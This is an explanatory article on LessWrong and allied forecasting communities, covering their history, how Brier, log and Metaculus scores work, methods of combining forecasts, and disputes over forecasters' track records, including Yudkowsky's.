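# LessWrong and the online communities that forecast technology

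## What are these communities, and where did they come from?

LessWrong is an internet forum and group blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and AI researcher, started it in February 2009, and Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now runs it. Anyone can read it, and anyone with an account can post essays and comments, which other users vote up or down. The writers are mostly volunteers, and many have technical jobs. A user called Screwtape ran the reader survey for 2024. Of the 279 people who answered, more than half worked or studied in computing, and the median age was 31.

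A loose set of blogs, websites and organisations has grown up around the LessWrong forum, and the people who take part often call themselves rationalists. Many of them put numerical probabilities on future events and later check how accurate they were. They do this for elections and epidemics, but most of all for technology, especially AI.

The habit of forecasting follows fairly directly from what the forum teaches. Yudkowsky's founding essays, known as the Sequences, treat belief as a matter of degree and recommend Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. Someone who accepts this needs a way to check whether their degrees of belief are any good. Forecasts are a better test than winning arguments because the predicted event either happens or doesn't. AI was an obvious subject to forecast, since Yudkowsky had begun studying reasoning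 because he worried about AI, and people who expect machines to overtake human experts want to know when.

### The basic terms

A probability forecast pairs a statement about the future with a number from 0% to 100%. In the LessWrong survey for 2023, 471 readers estimated the probability that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would release its model GPT-5 by the end of 2024. Their median estimate was 60%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the correct answer was no. Settling a question (the platforms mostly say "resolving") means deciding how it came out, using rules its author wrote beforehand, called settlement criteria.

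The exact wording of a question matters more than a newcomer might expect. The same survey included a question about the weight of Opportunity, a rover that NASA landed on Mars in 2004. The rover weighed 185 kilograms, while the whole package weighed 1,063 kilograms at launch. Anyone who answered with the launch figure got the question wrong, because it was about the rover alone.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, which can only be checked over many forecasts. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated the probability that their rover answer was within 10% of the truth. On average they said 22%, and about 12% of them were that close. The next year's survey asked for the number of interconnected rail stations in Tokyo. Respondents gave themselves a 20% chance on average, and none came within 10% of the answer. Screwtape later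 decided that it had been a poor question to pick. Two trivia questions reveal little about anyone's calibration, but they suggest that a community can value the skill without having much of it.

Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they reach. A near-term forecast is about something up to two years away, like the GPT-5 question, and a mid-term forecast is about something two to ten years away. Someone who makes near-term forecasts can learn from hundreds of outcomes within a few years. Mid-term forecasters get almost no such practice, because Metaculus, the best-known forecasting site, opened in 2015, barely more than ten years ago.

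An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level. For example, someone might put 10% on arrival before 2029, 50% on arrival before 2036, and 15% on 2060 or later. Two people's timelines may look ten years apart only because they have different levels in mind. The 2023 survey asked each reader for a single year, which is a crude summary of a timeline. The median reader expected AI to manage the intellectual tasks of human experts by 2030, and expected the Singularity, a loosely defined moment when technological change outruns human understanding, in 2040.

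### Idea futures

The oldest part of this history is a proposal for betting on science. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, worked as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA before he turned to economics. He proposed a market where people would bet on how a scientific controversy would turn out, much as traders bet on the future price of corn. He later found several earlier writers with similar ideas, though he believed he had taken the idea further. In *Idea Futures*, a 1996 web page, he dates his version to the autumn of 1988.

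In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward scholars for telling a story that insiders like, and seldom for being right. A scientist who backs an unpopular claim that later proves true may get the credit decades late, or never. Hanson wanted rules under which a person who sides with a minority and is right gains more than one who sides with the majority, and anyone who is wrong loses something. Bets already work this way. He found a precedent from about 1651, when chemical physicians, whom the established doctors kept out of the medical schools, offered to bet 300 florins on a trial of their methods. They would divide a few hundred sick people by lot, treat half, leave the other half to the schools, and compare the number of funerals.

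Hanson's best example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists accepted it. With a betting market, Hanson argued, Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying that his theory had at least a 20% chance of being proved right. Instead of just ridiculing him, his opponents would have had to either bet money to push that price down or let it stand and so concede that the theory deserved research.

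In the same story, Hanson imagined that a body of geologists might judge the question a century later, but few people will tie up money for that long. He answered that they would not need to, because the price would rise as the evidence came in and Wegener or his children could sell at a profit long before the judges met. That works only if other people keep trading in the meantime, and on an obscure question they may not. Hanson raised and discussed more than thirty objections himself, and claimed only that the idea was still plausible and worth more study.

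Within a few years, Sean Morgan put a working version on the web, a betting game called the Foresight Exchange. The economist Robin Hanson's biographical page dates the game to 1994 and lists it among the markets he helped design. It was the first website where any player could post a claim about the future and have strangers set its odds by betting. By June 1996 more than 1,500 players were betting on over 200 questions, all in play money because the law made real-money betting difficult. Hanson explained at the time that most countries banned such betting, and that a real-money market in the United States would have needed approval from the futures regulator, which still expected applicants to set up a physical trading pit. He thought that the game's odds were too optimistic and that real money would improve them. The legal obstacle remained, and most later sites also used play money or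 points.

### LessWrong and PredictionBook

Around 2001, Yudkowsky set up a mailing list called SL4. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his correspondents' reasoning exasperated him. He tried to teach people Bayes' theorem and failed. He withdrew to work on AI safety, the problem of keeping advanced AI from doing harm, but made less progress than he wanted and concluded that he first had to train people to do the work with him.

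In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias, about errors in people's thinking. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, using his posts from the blog as its initial content, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog. Ordinary users could post on the new forum from 5 March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Because Yudkowsky had shared a blog for more than two years with Hanson, the economist behind idea futures, many of the forum's first readers must have already been familiar with the argument for bets.

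Yudkowsky (2009) announced PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions, on 14 October in *Track your calibration*. Tricycle Developments, the company that hosted LessWrong, had built it. Users entered a prediction with a date and a probability, and later marked whether it had come true. The site then compared their probabilities with the outcomes. Few people had kept such records in notebooks, and the site did the arithmetic for them. Yudkowsky expected that users would find it hard to think of good short-term predictions and that their results would probably discourage them. He hoped they would challenge one another, and admitted that his colleague Michael Vassar had guessed the attendance at that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, far better than he had.

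People did use it, though perhaps less sociably than he hoped. At one point LessWrong's wiki listed more than 8,374 prediction topics on the site and more than 9,239 individual predictions that users had judged. That is little more than one judged prediction per topic, which suggests that most people used the public site to keep track of their own predictions. Vipul Naik describes this kind of use in *PredictionBook*. He joined in November 2016 and enters predictions in batches around the turn of the month, on things like Wikipedia page views, whether a product will still exist at a given date, and what technical improvements to expect by then.

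LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, with over 15,000 page views a day at its height, and then lost many of its best-known writers to local groups, other projects and their own blogs. The most popular of these blogs was Slate Star Codex, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander began in 2013 and replaced with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Activity on LessWrong was lowest in 2016 and 2017. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered, according to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. By then much of the forecasting was happening elsewhere.

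### Tournaments, platforms and teams

The academic branch developed separately. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had spent two decades scoring the predictions of political experts, led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers from 2011. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran until 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events around the world, mostly less than a year ahead, and Tetlock's team picked out the most accurate as "superforecasters". The project let researchers test by experiment who forecasts well and whether training helps. One of the rival entries was DAGGRE, a prediction market that Hanson helped to design at George Mason.

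Metaculus brought this kind of forecasting to science and technology. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. Users give probabilities, or ranges for a number or date, and the site combines them into a community prediction. AI timelines need date ranges, which the Foresight Exchange, built around the price of a claim, could not express directly. Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) described another advantage. US rules limited real-money markets to a few kinds of bet, usually on big subjects such as elections. Metaculus forecasters played for points, so the site could host questions about when the first genetically engineered baby would be born or whether SpaceX would reach Mars by 2030.

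Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. It is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so traders can read the price as a probability. Its currency, mana, is play money. Manifold returned to a model close to that of the Foresight Exchange, where users wrote their own claims in the 1990s, but made it easier to create and trade in markets. One person can open a market within minutes on a matter that interests a handful of friends, such as whether a particular user will finish *War and Peace* this year, and a program is always ready to trade, so nobody has to wait for another bettor.

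PredictionBook was becoming hard to maintain. Its builders had ended up at Bellroy, a company that makes wallets and bags (Bellroy, *PredictionBook*). In July 2023 the programmer Adam Binks wrote to the maintainers to introduce Fatebook, a site inspired by PredictionBook (adam-binks, 2023, *Notice of related project*). Michael Webb, who ran the maintenance team, replied in the same discussion that Bellroy was abandoning the programming framework behind PredictionBook and would soon have nobody able to keep the site secure. He urged users to move off the site, and Bellroy archived the code in January 2024.

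Fatebook keeps predictions private unless the user shares them, and it sends an email when one falls due. It also works inside the chat program Slack, so a team can record forecasts about its own projects where it already talks. Users could import their old predictions, but at first the import dropped the headings that groups of predictions shared, so some predictions showed only a date and no longer made sense.

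The forecasters Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland formed Samotsvety, a small team that made its name on Foretell, a forecasting site that a Georgetown University research centre opened in 2020. A charity or a worried reader could now get an answer, and the reasons for it, from a few people with a strong record of scored forecasts, misses included. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the team published its estimate of the risk of a nuclear strike on London.

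Daniel Kokotajlo, a long-standing LessWrong writer, founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI. The scenario gave readers many more details to check than a bare probability would have.

### Overlaps and differences

Most LessWrong readers who answered the 2024 survey did not consider themselves part of the forecasting community: 11% said they were members, 27% said "sorta", and 62% said no. The share of members among all readers is probably lower, because people who fill in a long survey tend to be keener. For example, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page, which Screwtape attributed to who chooses to answer. More respondents, 26%, called themselves members of the effective altruism community.

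The same names keep turning up among the people who do forecast. Lifland of Samotsvety, who wrote *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, was active in the same year on Metaculus, Foretell and Tetlock's public site, Good Judgment Open, and later joined the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, and his grant programme gave Manifold early funding. He also hosts a yearly forecasting contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* profiles its leading entrants, including a psychologist who had learned on Metaculus and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. A later round drew 2,975 participants, most of them human, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. Binks's organisation, Sage, also publishes the AI Digest, which ran a survey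 on AI progress. The AI Futures Project helped to analyse the survey in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI.

Their funding overlaps as well. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to effective altruism, granted Metaculus $5.5 million in 2022. Manifold received $1.5 million from the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was founded by a prominent effective altruist and collapsed that year.

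Agreement between these groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. If Metaculus, Manifold and a LessWrong survey give similar dates for some advance in AI, part of the reason may be that some of the same people answered all three after reading the same essays.

The groups differ most in who writes and settles the questions. On Manifold, the person who opens a market words it and usually settles it too, so there are many markets and their quality varies. Metaculus users can propose questions, but moderators review them before anyone forecasts, so there are fewer questions and they are more carefully written. Fatebook users normally write, forecast and settle their own questions, which is fine for learning about their own calibration but does little to convince anyone else. In Tetlock's tournaments, IARPA rather than the forecasters supplied and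 settled the questions. At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's staff choose the milestones, build the models and publish their own timelines, leaving it mostly to outsiders to turn the claims into questions that somebody else can settle.

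## How is a probability forecast scored, and how are many combined?

Once a question settles, a scoring rule turns the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome into a score. The choice of rule matters because people learn to forecast for the score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* opens with a rule that looks fair: a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, so 80% on something that happens earns 0.8. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the true probability, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, but 5% earns 0.80 and 0% earns 0.83. Under this rule, forecasters get the highest average score by rounding their probabilities to 0% or 100%.

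A proper scoring rule does not have this flaw, because forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Most scores used on forecasting sites are versions of two such rules, the Brier score and the log score.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published his score in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

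Brier score = (q − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their questions, and lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

To see why the rule is proper, take a forecaster who believes that the probability is p but states q. In their own view they have a probability p of scoring (1 − q)² and a probability 1 − p of scoring q², so they expect

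p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which is the uncertainty in the event itself, but does control (q − p)², which is zero only when q = p. This second term is the exact penalty for shading a forecast. Someone who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. If they say 90% to sound decisive, they expect a worse score of 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% without considering the question.

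### Calibration is not skill

Suppose ten questions settle and seven come out yes. Ana said 70% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.21. Ben said 90% on the seven that happened and 20% on the three that didn't, and he scores 0.019. Ben's forecasts are far more useful because Ana's don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

Strictly speaking, Ben is the worse calibrated of the two. The things he called 90% likely happened every time, and the things he called 20% likely never did, so he was too cautious. The Brier score splits exactly into parts that show this:

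Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

The parts are calculated by first grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, here 70%. Base uncertainty is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and Ben's is 0.019 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.019. All of Ben's remaining error is miscalibration, which he could fix by stating probabilities closer to 0% and 100%.

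Ten questions are too few to establish any of this about a real person. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts are perfectly calibrated would see exactly seven out of ten come true only about 27% of the time. Calibration is also the easier of the two skills to learn. LessWrong's guide to forecasting says that most people are overconfident, and recommends practising on factual questions and giving a probability for each answer. Such practice would have helped Ben a little, but it would not have taught Ana to distinguish the seven events that happened from the three that didn't.

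Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (Lehmann, 2025) compared forecasts on thirteen Metaculus questions about whether a currency would fall past some threshold against the dollar. Metaculus's combined forecast scored 0.0725, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, but only one of the thirteen came out yes, so low probabilities were bound to score well. A random-walk model, which starts from today's rate and adds random daily changes of the usual size, scored better, at 0.0421.

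### The log score and Metaculus's versions of it

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Under this rule, higher scores are better. A forecaster who gave 100% to the actual outcome scores 0, and all others score below 0. The rule is also proper. A forecaster who believes p and states q has an expected score of p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p.

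The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who says 99.9% gets 0.998, which is only slightly worse. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Someone who says 100% and is wrong gets minus infinity, and so does their average, however well they forecast later. Metaculus chose the log score because one of its aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. Hanson also based a formula for running prediction markets on the log score.

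Since raw log scores are always negative on yes-or-no questions, users found them hard to read, and Metaculus rescales them in two ways. The baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who knows nothing and says 50%:

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% earns 0, and certainty would earn 100 if it were right. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if it is right and −132 if it is wrong. Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the lowest possible score is −897.

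The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives it as

peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln g)

where g is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the others gave to the actual outcome (multiply the n probabilities together and take the nth root). A peer score of 10 means that ln p is 0.1 higher than ln g, so p is about 1.105 times g. The forecaster put about 10.5% more probability on what happened than the others did. That is 10.5% of the others' figure, not 10.5 percentage points: if the others' figure was 40%, a peer score of 10 goes to someone who said about 44%. That is a small edge on one question and an impressive one as an average over hundreds.

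Everyone's peer scores on a question add up to zero, so a hard question does not make everyone's score worse, as it does with the Brier score. But a forecaster's peer score depends on who else forecast the question, so an average forecaster among novices can look very good.

Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its author changes it, so someone who is right early earns more than someone who is right only in the last week. Someone who joins halfway through gets nothing for the first half.

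The same averaging leads to a rule that new users often find unfair. If a question settles early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero, which lowers the score of everyone who was right. Its documentation gives the example of Alex, an employee who has a 20% chance of losing their job in this week's review and, if they survive that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. Alex's honest forecast for "Will I be fired this year?" is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. But the question can only settle early if the answer is yes. Without the rule, Alex could forecast 99% this week and 5% afterwards and expect a baseline score of 68, compared with 36 for forecasting honestly. With the rule, the expected scores are 48 and 56. Many technology questions have this form, since "Will X happen before 2030?" can settle as yes at any time but as no only at the end.

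For questions whose answer is a date or a quantity, the forecaster draws a probability curve, and the log score depends only on the height of that curve at the true answer. Metaculus adds a thin uniform layer to every curve so that nobody gets a score of minus infinity. If an event arrives in 2032, someone who put nearly all their probability on 2031 may score the same as someone who put nearly all of it on 2050. In a Metaculus survey, many users said they found this counterintuitive, but preferences were fairly evenly split between this kind of score and one that rewards near misses, and Metaculus kept the one it had.

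No scoring formula removes luck. When Metaculus first tried ranking people by average peer score, the winners had each answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had each answered between 30 and 40. Eventually it gave anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each scored zero, to reach 40. This pulls a lucky beginner's average towards zero without excluding anyone from the ranking.

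### Ways of combining forecasts

The mean of several people's forecasts never has a worse Brier score than those people get on average, whatever their skill. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 20% and 60%, so that their mean is 30%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.537 and the mean forecast scores 0.490. If it doesn't, their scores average 0.137 and the mean forecast scores 0.090. The gain is 0.047 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts, a measure of how far apart they are. The mean can easily do worse than the best of the three forecasters, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

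*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customised methods that need data on each forecaster's past performance. The choice of method substantially changes the combined forecast for the three forecasts above.

| Method | What it involves | Result for 10%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
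| Mean | Add the probabilities and divide by three | 30% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds and take the cube root | 26% |
| Trimming | Drop the highest and the lowest, then combine the rest | 20% |
| Weighting | Count the 60% twice, say because it is the newest, then take the geometric mean of odds | 33% |
| Pushing towards 0 or 1 | Take the geometric mean of odds and raise it to a power, here 1.5 | 17% |

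The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. The three forecasts of 10%, 20% and 60% correspond to odds of 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2, whose product is 1/24. The cube root of 1/24 is 0.347, and odds of 0.347 correspond to a probability of 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.

### Mean or geometric mean?

The mean and the geometric mean of odds stay close unless someone gives an extreme forecast. If the 10% forecast above were 0.1% instead, the mean would fall only from 30% to 27%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 26% to 7%. The median would stay at 20%. Whether a fall as large as the one to 7% is sensible depends on whether the person who said 0.1% had good evidence for it.

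*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. One theoretical reason is that it is the only one of these methods that updates the group's forecast as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose new evidence leads every forecaster to double their odds. The three forecasts become 18%, 33% and 75%, and the geometric mean of their odds also doubles. The mean of the probabilities rises from 30% to 42%, but doubling the odds of a 30% forecast gives 46%.

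*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a LessWrong post, argues against combining forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, the combined forecast should be one third for each event, which is what the mean of the probabilities gives. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% each, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%. The post also argues that someone who thinks one of the experts is right, but has no idea which, should take the plain mean. In addition, one careless forecast close enough to zero can pull the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero.

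Readers disagreed in the comments. One imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying. Another reader simulated experts who each check on the same unfolding events at a random moment. Those who checked later tended to know more and make more extreme forecasts, so the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean.

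I don't think either side wins the theoretical argument in general, because they have different situations in mind. Sevilla's own advice also depends on the situation. For several models that can't all be true, such as one in which advanced AI grows out of today's methods and another in which it comes from simulating brains, Sevilla recommends taking the mean across the models. If the forecasts include badly calibrated outliers that can't be removed, Sevilla recommends the median.

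Evidence from real forecasts slightly favours the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla relies partly on Simon M, a forum user who compared the methods on about 850 settled Metaculus questions. The geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. When Simon M gave recent forecasts more weight, all three improved, to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122. Sevilla concludes that the weights matter much more than the kind of average.

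### What Samotsvety and Metaculus do

For its nuclear forecast, Samotsvety (2022) removed the highest and lowest answers because the outliers were so extreme, then took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. Simon M's comparison supports the averaging step. The trimming step rests more on judgement, and Sevilla admits to having no clear way to detect or handle outliers. In a small team, trimming may discard the forecast of the only person who noticed something the others missed.

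Metaculus combines forecasts using a median that gives recent ones more weight. The median did slightly worse than the geometric mean in Simon M's comparison, but it suits a site that anyone can join because a handful of careless or mischievous users can hardly move it. The extra weight on recent forecasts reduces the influence of people who answer once and never come back. *Kairosis (2024)* describes another way to discount old forecasts, which is to find the last time that opinion shifted and favour the forecasts made since. Metaculus also hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence the rest.

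Weighting people by their past accuracy often does worse than taking a plain average, because estimates of how good each forecaster is are noisy. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle. A Metaculus employee tested a simple version of weighting in *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, using 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. Groups of the five to thirty people with the best records almost always did worse than the median of everyone. The top five even did worse than the crowd without them. Dropping the people with the worst records did not help either.

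Part of the explanation may be that a large crowd contains somebody who has read today's news, while ten excellent forecasters may not have looked at the question for months. The test's participants forecasted separately, in their spare time, so the result is weak evidence about a team like Samotsvety, whose members discuss a question before they answer.

For years Metaculus also ran a more complex formula, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted each user by their past record and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. It beat the other methods in most of the employee's comparisons, but the margin could be tiny. On questions that settled in 2021, it scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. Metaculus retired the formula in November 2024.

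### Pushing the result towards 0 or 1

There is a good argument for making a combined forecast more extreme than the average of its parts. Suppose that an event starts out at 50% and two experts find separate pieces of evidence, each of which divides the odds by three. Each expert says 25%, so any average of their forecasts is also 25%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would divide the odds by three twice, to 1 to 9, and say 10%.

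The example comes from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which also considers a case where the event started at 10% and each expert separately moved up to 25%. The right combined answer would then be 50%. Combining forecasts should push the answer away from the probability the forecasters started with, which the usual formula assumes is 50%.

Sevilla cites a 2014 study, led by Ville Satopää, in which pushing combined forecasts away from 50% worked well. It covered about 1,300 forecasters and 69 questions on world politics. On Metaculus the gains are less clear. When Simon M raised the combined odds to the power 2.5, the Brier score improved by 0.001 but the log score got worse by 0.016, presumably because it penalizes a few confident misses much more heavily. Metaculus users have also become better calibrated over the years, so there is less excess caution to correct.

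Sevilla suggests choosing the power by checking what would have worked on the same community's past forecasts, and later tried pushing forecasts away from the share of questions that come out yes instead of from 50%. That share was 36% across 899 settled Metaculus questions, and pushing away from it gave a Brier score of 0.106, compared with 0.111 for pushing away from 50%. Nobody could have known the 36% in advance, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. The benefit of such corrections doesn't always last. Sevilla had earlier recommended a different adjustment that did well on Metaculus data, but withdrew the advice when a rerun of the test no longer showed any benefit.

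### Is a number for a one-off event false precision?

We can estimate how often a coin lands heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't rerun next month to see how often a nuclear war starts. A critic may therefore reasonably ask what a 0.1% forecast of nuclear war next month measures. The objection is strongest where no similar event has happened before, as with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

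Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a moderate version of this view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They advise governments to use AGI forecasts to work out which scenarios to prepare for, rather than to argue over precise probabilities. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They also point out that experts in the same organisations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that the wording of a survey question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. An official who hears that something has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that figure.

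Forecasters can fairly answer the objection about repetition by pointing out that scoring rules test the person, so the events don't need to resemble each other. Each election happens only once, but anyone can check a forecaster's calibration across many elections. It is harder to check whether skill at forecasting elections carries over to unprecedented events. Very small probabilities are also hard to check. If one forecaster says 0.1% on each of a thousand questions and another says 0.01%, about one event should happen if the first is right, and probably none if the second is. It would therefore take thousands of settled questions to tell which forecaster was right.

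The other reply is that words such as "likely" are no more honest than numbers and make disagreement harder to see. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their senior colleagues, later asked them what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers also help people find where they disagree. LessWrong's guide gives the example of Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who split the risk of a permanent AI catastrophe before 2100 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to about 35%. A reader who thinks this is far too high can say which step they dispute.

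The scoring rules also show how much precision is worth having. Someone who believes 73% and rounds it to 70% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to their expected Brier score, which is negligible. Rounding 1% up to 5% adds only a little more to the Brier score, but its expected penalty on the log score is about eleven times that of the first rounding. The second digit of a middling forecast usually matters little, but the difference between 1% and 5% can determine whether a risk is worth spending money on.

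Planners who follow RAND's advice still have to make rough probability judgements, because with a limited budget they must decide which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for. RAND's warning about precise figures applies more strongly to combined forecasts. Eleven members of Samotsvety once estimated the probability that AI with the wrong goals would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The team dropped the highest and lowest, took the geometric mean of odds, and reported 25%. On its own, that figure would hide as much disagreement as the word "possible", so it helped that the team also published the range. Sevilla recommends giving the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the individual forecasts, along with the number of forecasters.

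## How are forecasters held to their predictions?

Only people who submit forecasts get scores. People usually make confident public claims about technology in essays, interviews and social media posts, where nobody has to give a probability. LessWrong and neighbouring communities have a norm that anyone who speaks confidently about the future should be able to show earlier forecasts and how they turned out. When someone has no such record, critics sometimes grade that person's old statements or offer a bet.

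### What a track record needs

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) describes a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, though nobody can say when, and who claims to have predicted the fall whenever the market drops. Jotto999 argues that forecasters deserve credit only for predictions they wrote down beforehand, in wording clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened. The forecasts must also include probabilities so that others can check calibration, and there must be enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

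When people compare records, someone other than the forecaster should also have settled the questions, and the forecasters should have answered the same ones. PredictionBook, the site Yudkowsky announced in 2009, required neither. Suppose one user gives 99% to each of a hundred daily routines, and 99 of them happen. Another user gives 60% to the likelier winner in each of a hundred close elections and is perfectly calibrated. The first user's Brier score is about 0.01 and the second's is 0.24, where lower is better, yet the second user may be a much better forecaster.

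Leaving wrong predictions unmarked also distorts a user's record. A user who gives 70% to a hundred events, of which only 60 happen, is overconfident. But if the user marks all 60 successes and only 26 of the 40 failures, the site counts 60 out of 86, or about 70%, and the user looks well calibrated. This can happen without any dishonesty if the user loses interest in predictions that went wrong.

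When a prediction is loosely worded, even an honest judge can score it too generously. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil say that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. Luu repeats the comparison in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Luu may be a strict grader, but two readers can only disagree that much if the predictions can be read in very different ways. Luu also recalls the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1971 that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. When it did, he replied that the English were having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else.

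### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Jotto999 mainly criticized Yudkowsky. Metaculus's community prediction for a weak form of AGI moved about five years closer in April 2022, and by about as much again in May, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. Yudkowsky mocked such forecasters on Twitter for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", toward views he had reached years earlier. He had not published a probability distribution of his own. He had said that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that thinking about AGI dates was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that practice improves stated probabilities, as Tetlock found, and that Yudkowsky could not know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

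The post drew more than a hundred comments. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only to be right about AI where Metaculus was wrong, not to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo believed the same of his own AGI forecasts but admitted he had little record to show. Jotto999 accepted part of the objection and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post.

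Yudkowsky replied that his April tweet, which asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, had implied that the date would move again. It moved within a month, so he counted the tweet as a successful prediction. Eli Tyre, another forum user, pointed out that if the date had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A user called artifex added that the Metaculus date was so volatile that most forecasters there would have expected it to move by five years at some point in three years. The Metaculus date later moved from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, then back to 2038.

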